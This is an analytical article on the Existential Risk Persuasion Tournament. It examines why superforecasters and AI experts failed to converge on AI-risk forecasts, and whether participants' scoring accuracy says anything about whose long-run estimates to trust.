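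But at least one argument, that isolated groups of people would be very hard to kill, should have lowered the experts' forecasts. It could have persuaded an expert who started from Ord's broader 10% to lower their forecast without thinking AI was any safer. If so, the experts' forecasts for extinction should have fallen by more than their forecasts for AI catastrophe, where isolated survivors hardly matter. A researcher with the first-stage data could easily check this.

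Some people did change their minds because of what others wrote. Karger, who followed the discussions, remembered cases where one participant pointed out a key fact and another replied that they needed to update. These cases were too rare, or too evenly balanced in both directions, to move the medians much. Karger concluded that persuasion was "largely a wash" overall.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. This is evidence against the idea that more participation alone would have brought the groups together, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because participants chose how active to be. Those who wrote the most may have had the firmest opinions, and people can write many comments without reading much of what others wrote.

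### What ideal reasoners would do

The organizers had expected more movement. The abstract of the working paper *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) says the "most puzzling scientific question" is why rational forecasters, who could earn money by persuading each other, did not converge after months of debate.

The puzzle comes from a result about ideal reasoners. If two people start with the same probabilities, see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule, they must end with the same forecast. That much is obvious. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved something more surprising, which is that they don't even need to share their evidence. It is enough for them to know each other's forecasts, under these conditions:

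- They had the same probabilities before either of them learned anything that the other didn't know. Economists call this a common prior.
- Both update by Bayes' rule.
- Their current forecasts are common knowledge. Each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

A probability can convey evidence even when it is given without reasons. In an invented example, Dana, a superforecaster, and Hugo, an AI expert, both start with a 1% probability that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 99. Dana then learns something that is four times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is dangerous, which lowers her odds to 1 to 396, or about 0.25%. Hugo learns something that is eight times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is harmless, which raises his odds to 8 to 99, or about 7.5%.

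Hugo and Dana both started at 1%, so each can use the other's new estimate to work out how strong that person's evidence was, without any explanation of it. Hugo's 7.5% implies evidence that multiplied the odds by 8, and Dana's 0.25% implies evidence that divided them by 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 8 and divide by 4, which gives 2 to 99, or about 2%.

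Real forecasters can't interpret each other's forecasts so precisely, but they could at least compromise. The midpoint between the two groups' first-stage medians, calculated in log-odds, is about 1.8%. The experts' median moved a little more than halfway to that midpoint, while the superforecasters' median moved away from it.

Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris an exchange that shows how far some participants were from Aumann's ideal. An expert said their forecast came from Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's belief and "just an opinion that you're deferring to". In Aumann's setting, a rational person's opinion is evidence, because it reflects whatever that person has learned. The superforecaster's reply makes sense only if Ord had no relevant information, had reasoned badly or had started from different assumptions.

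The common prior is the condition that most clearly failed in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological risks. A general belief that civilization is fragile, or that it usually copes with threats, explains this pattern better than evidence about AI, which can't easily explain why someone is also more worried about nuclear war.

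Sharing evidence may not bring people closer together if they start from different priors. Suppose Dana starts at 0.2% and Hugo at 5%, and they read the same hundred articles and agree about what each one shows. Each article shifts both estimates by the same amount in log-odds, so the gap between them on that scale never changes. Discussion can close such a gap only if they find out where their starting points came from and one of them decides that theirs was unreasonable.

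The superforecasters could also discount the experts' forecasts because of doubts about how the experts were selected, and the experts could discount the superforecasters' forecasts because their record was short-range. If Hugo would have said 5% whatever the evidence, Dana learns nothing from hearing his forecast. Both doubts are reasonable, so two people who hold them can rationally keep disagreeing. The lack of convergence therefore doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, though some participants probably did.

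### Did people look for evidence that they were right?

In the 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues write that "neither side materially moved the other's views." This is a fair summary for the superforecasters but slightly understates the change among the experts, whose median halved. Karger and colleagues explain the result by describing participants as "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts. On this account, people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely as the risk of an embarrassing score fell.

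Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues had described existential risk as a field where feedback on accuracy is slow, which gives people less reason to look for flaws in their own arguments.

As evidence, Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

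We would expect the first finding if distant deadlines let people indulge their beliefs, but also if people sincerely think that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar explanation for why the groups agreed about the near future. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who expect very different futures can make almost the same forecasts for the next few years.

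The agreement between the most and least worried participants also means less than it seems to. The groups were sorted by their beliefs about AI risk, so they were certain to differ on it. Only their agreement on the short-run questions is informative, and those questions were about things like computing costs, on which the two groups had no particular reason to disagree.

The pattern also depends on how we measure extremity. For AI extinction, the ratio between the groups' medians was much larger for 2030 than for 2100. The 2030 ratio is not very reliable, but it doesn't fit a simple pattern of people becoming more extreme for later deadlines.

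On the second finding, overestimating other people's worry may reflect the common tendency to assume that others share one's views, but it could also be a sensible inference. If I think the evidence supports a 10% risk and believe that other participants are careful, I should expect many of them to be near 10% too. My prediction will be too high, but I made it because I trusted them. The finding would be much better evidence of closed minds if the overestimates persisted after people had spent weeks reading their teammates' lower forecasts.

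Both findings concern people who were worried about AI, but the account is meant to explain why neither side moved. Skeptics could look for confirmation just as easily, and a forecast of 0.001% is as extreme in log-odds as one of 99.999%. The superforecasters were the group whose median moved away from the other's. To explain that in the same way, we would need to know whether skeptics underestimated other people's forecasts and whether their own forecasts also became more extreme for distant dates.

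The most direct test would compare persuasion on near and distant questions. If expecting to be scored makes people open-minded, the groups should have moved further towards each other on questions about 2024 than on questions about 2100. The XPT data don't allow this comparison, because too few people answered the short-run questions early in the tournament. The confirmation account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect and fits other explanations about as well.

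Some participants may have changed their minds without updating their forecasts. They earned nothing for the accuracy of their own long-run forecasts, so someone whose opinion had shifted from 5% to 3% had no financial reason to change the number. If they left it at 5%, they would look the same in the records as someone whose opinion hadn't shifted.

### Was the format to blame?

Karger partly agreed with the participants who blamed the comment threads. He told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody had to spend two hours on a call working through a disagreement, and that the organizers had not stepped in when two people failed to converge. These conditions and the lack of privacy are good reasons to think that the groups could have moved closer together than they did in the XPT.

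The smaller and more intensive follow-up in 2023 also produced little movement, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Its participants estimated that learning the answer to one of the most useful short-run questions they could find would narrow their 20-point gap by only about one point.

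## Whether better-scoring forecasters gave lower AI-risk estimates

Neither group persuaded the other, so anyone who wants a single estimate of AI risk has to decide whose forecasts to trust more. Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but we can check whether participants who did well on tasks with known answers were more or less worried about AI. Those who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts were less worried than the rest, while those who most accurately forecast events up to 2025 were about as worried as everyone else.

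### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Participants earned a reciprocal score for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Hadshar gives the median AI forecasts of the top-scoring fifth of each group:

| Outcome | Top scorers | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 16 | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
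| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 16 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 5 | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

The median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 3% among all experts. The top-scoring superforecasters' estimate was about a quarter of their group's, and the top-scoring experts' was about a twelfth of theirs. The top-scoring experts' estimate was therefore less than three times the top-scoring superforecasters', compared with about eight times for the full groups. For catastrophe by 2100, the top-scoring experts' estimate was a quarter of their group's, while the top-scoring superforecasters' was only slightly below theirs.

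Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores were less worried about AI, and FRI thought this might be a reason to give the lower estimates more weight. There is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores are more accurate on short-run questions. If they are also more accurate on long-run questions, their estimates should count for more. The pattern held within both groups, so it doesn't simply reflect superforecasters scoring higher and worrying less. But FRI said there was too little evidence to establish that reciprocal scores are linked to long-run accuracy, and left readers to decide.

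The experts' figures are the easiest to doubt, because the median of five people is just the third-highest answer. Suppose the five had answered 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.24%, 2% and 5%. If a slightly different scoring formula had replaced the first person with someone who answered 3%, the median would have risen from 0.24% to 2%. Even if the five were a random sample of experts who are good at this task, there would be a 6% chance that the median of all such experts lies outside the range of their answers. The correlation across everyone in the group is better evidence than the median of these five.

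Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well, so the scores are a poor reason to trust superforecasters over experts. The scores might still be a reason to trust some experts over others, unless people worried about AI scored badly for a reason unrelated to their judgment of AI.

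There is a plausible reason of this kind. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a typical view finds it easy to predict the group, and someone with an unusual view finds it hard. Imagine that the experts' median is 3%. Ivan's own forecast is 0.01% and Jo's is 20%, and their own views pull their predictions of the experts' median away from 3%:

| Forecaster | Own forecast | Predicted median | Error in percentage points | Wrong by a factor of |
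|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.8 | 15 |
| Jo | 20% | 8% | 5 | 2.7 |

If the organizers measured errors in percentage points, Ivan would get the better score despite being wrong by a much larger factor. A prediction can be at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high, so this scoring favors people with low estimates. Scoring by ratios would favor Jo. Researchers should check whether the link between high scores and low estimates holds under a different scoring formula before treating it as a sign of good judgment.

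The choice of formula also affects whether the top scorers look typical. The top-scoring superforecasters' estimate for AI extinction was 0.088%, which is only 0.3 percentage points below their own group's median. As a ratio, though, it is far from that median and even further from the experts'. Having a typical view could therefore explain their success if the gap is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as a ratio.

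Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. This is largely the same finding as the link between high risk estimates and low reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence against the worried participants. Misjudging what other people thought is also different from being wrong about AI.

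The 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues tested how different incentives affect accuracy. It didn't test whether the people who are best at predicting others' forecasts are also the best at predicting events, so it can't settle the matter.

There is also some evidence in the other direction. A commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done very well in a public forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were only a few cases and that forecasters in the same community influence one another.

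Researchers could learn more from the existing data by ranking forecasters only on long-run questions unrelated to catastrophe. Forecasters' concern about AI would then have less effect on their scores. If the high scorers still gave lower estimates of AI risk, FRI's argument would be considerably stronger.

### Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions

Unlike reciprocal scores, which compare people with each other, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report compares forecasts with what happened. It covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

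Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the XPT.

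However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast did better than most individuals, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule. FRI's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, and would continue to do well until an unprecedented disaster happened.

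The near-tie between the groups also hides errors in opposite directions. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the experts were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

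Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On four AI tests, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The superforecasters expected less of new technology in both climate and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but less accurate on AI. The two groups tied overall, but the experts might have come out ahead if there had been more AI questions and fewer climate questions. The "experts" were also different people in each field, so we can learn little from the tie about how AI specialists compare with superforecasters on AI.

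### Why the correlation was near zero

FRI then found no consistent link between participants' short-run accuracy and how high they estimated long-run risks to be. It sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared their median risk estimates for 2100. It also calculated correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various risks. All were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

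The near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and AI-risk estimates removes one possible argument for either side, but it doesn't show that the two groups are equally reliable about 2100. Participants' heights would probably also have been nearly uncorrelated with their risk estimates, and that wouldn't show that 0.38% and 3% were equally good forecasts. The result is informative only if short-run accuracy measures an ability that matters for forecasting AI risk, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

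The worried and unworried participants had made similar short-run forecasts, which limits what their accuracy scores can show about AI risk. In a 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that FRI had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and had found hardly any short-run questions on which their medians differed much. People who give the same forecasts get the same accuracy scores, whatever happens. If worried and unworried people answer alike, the correlation between accuracy and AI-risk estimates has to be close to zero, even if one side is completely right about 2100. For this reason, Karger expected a "muddy picture" months before FRI had the results.

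The test could also have missed a real link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and among 30 AI experts it would have to reach about 0.36. Luck makes detection harder still. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in people's scores came from lasting differences in skill, and the rest from luck and from which questions they happened to answer. A true correlation of 0.25 between skill and worry would then appear as

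$$0.25\times\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.14,$$

which is too small to count as significant in the XPT. The 30% is invented, but 38 questions are not many for measuring an individual's skill, and not everyone answered all of them.

A further reason is that extinction is much rarer than the events on which forecasters usually prove their skill. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous asked about events that the question writers thought were between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit of the methods that worked there to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping. They were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who had dismissed superforecasting as useless for extreme risks. Tetlock and his coauthors thought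 this went too far, but agreed that no one had tested superforecasters on such risks.

Their rough figures for forecasting skill help to show the difficulty. Suppose forecasters raise an alarm whenever an event seems likely enough, and set the bar so that they catch half of the events that happen. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that superforecasters would also raise false alarms for 16% of the events that don't happen, and ordinary forecasters for 31%. If both kept exactly the same skill for rare events, the share of their alarms that proved right would be:

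| How common the event is | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in 100 | 57% | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' alarms are clearly more useful for common events. More than 99% of everyone's alarms are false when the events are rare, and it would take a very long record to see who was better, which is impossible to get for extinction.

Karger said in the interview that the true risk could lie outside the range between the two medians even if one group had clearly been more accurate on the short-run questions. Both groups may misjudge very small probabilities, and neither was a random sample. For example, three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks.

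### What the 2030 questions can add

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Some bear more directly on the disagreement about AI than the test scores did. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and US spending on computer research. The answers could show whether AI is starting to transform the economy, which the AI experts thought more likely than the superforecasters did.

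The question with the sharpest disagreement is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 9%. Suppose a reader starts out undecided about which group understands AI progress better, and treats the two medians as rival predictions. Under Bayes' rule, the reader should update as follows:

| Outcome by 2030 | Chance that the experts understand AI progress better |
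|---|---|
| Bostrom says AGI exists | 90% |
| Bostrom doesn't | 48% |

A "yes" would show that AI had advanced quickly, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, but it wouldn't show that AI was likely to kill anyone. Both groups expected a "no", so that result would barely help the superforecasters. The 90% figure also puts too much weight on one question. Only five AI experts answered the versions for 2050 and 2100, so the 9% may come from just as few people.

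The 2030 results can also show how quickly accuracy declines for more distant dates. Participants forecast the same hydrogen and carbon-capture quantities for 2024 and 2030, so a difference in accuracy between those years is less likely to come from one question being harder than another. A few such questions won't measure the decline precisely, but a steep drop within eight years would be a good reason to distrust everyone's forecasts for 2100.

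FRI also plans to check whether people who were accurate over five to eight years have different views on existential risk from those who weren't. This should be a better test than the 2025 one, because the expectations of worried and unworried participants will have had more time to diverge. How good a test it is will still depend on how much their forecasts for 2030 differed.

The catastrophe forecasts themselves will hardly help show which group is more accurate. The experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens by then, a reader who started out 50% confident in each group should be only 50.1% confident in the superforecasters.
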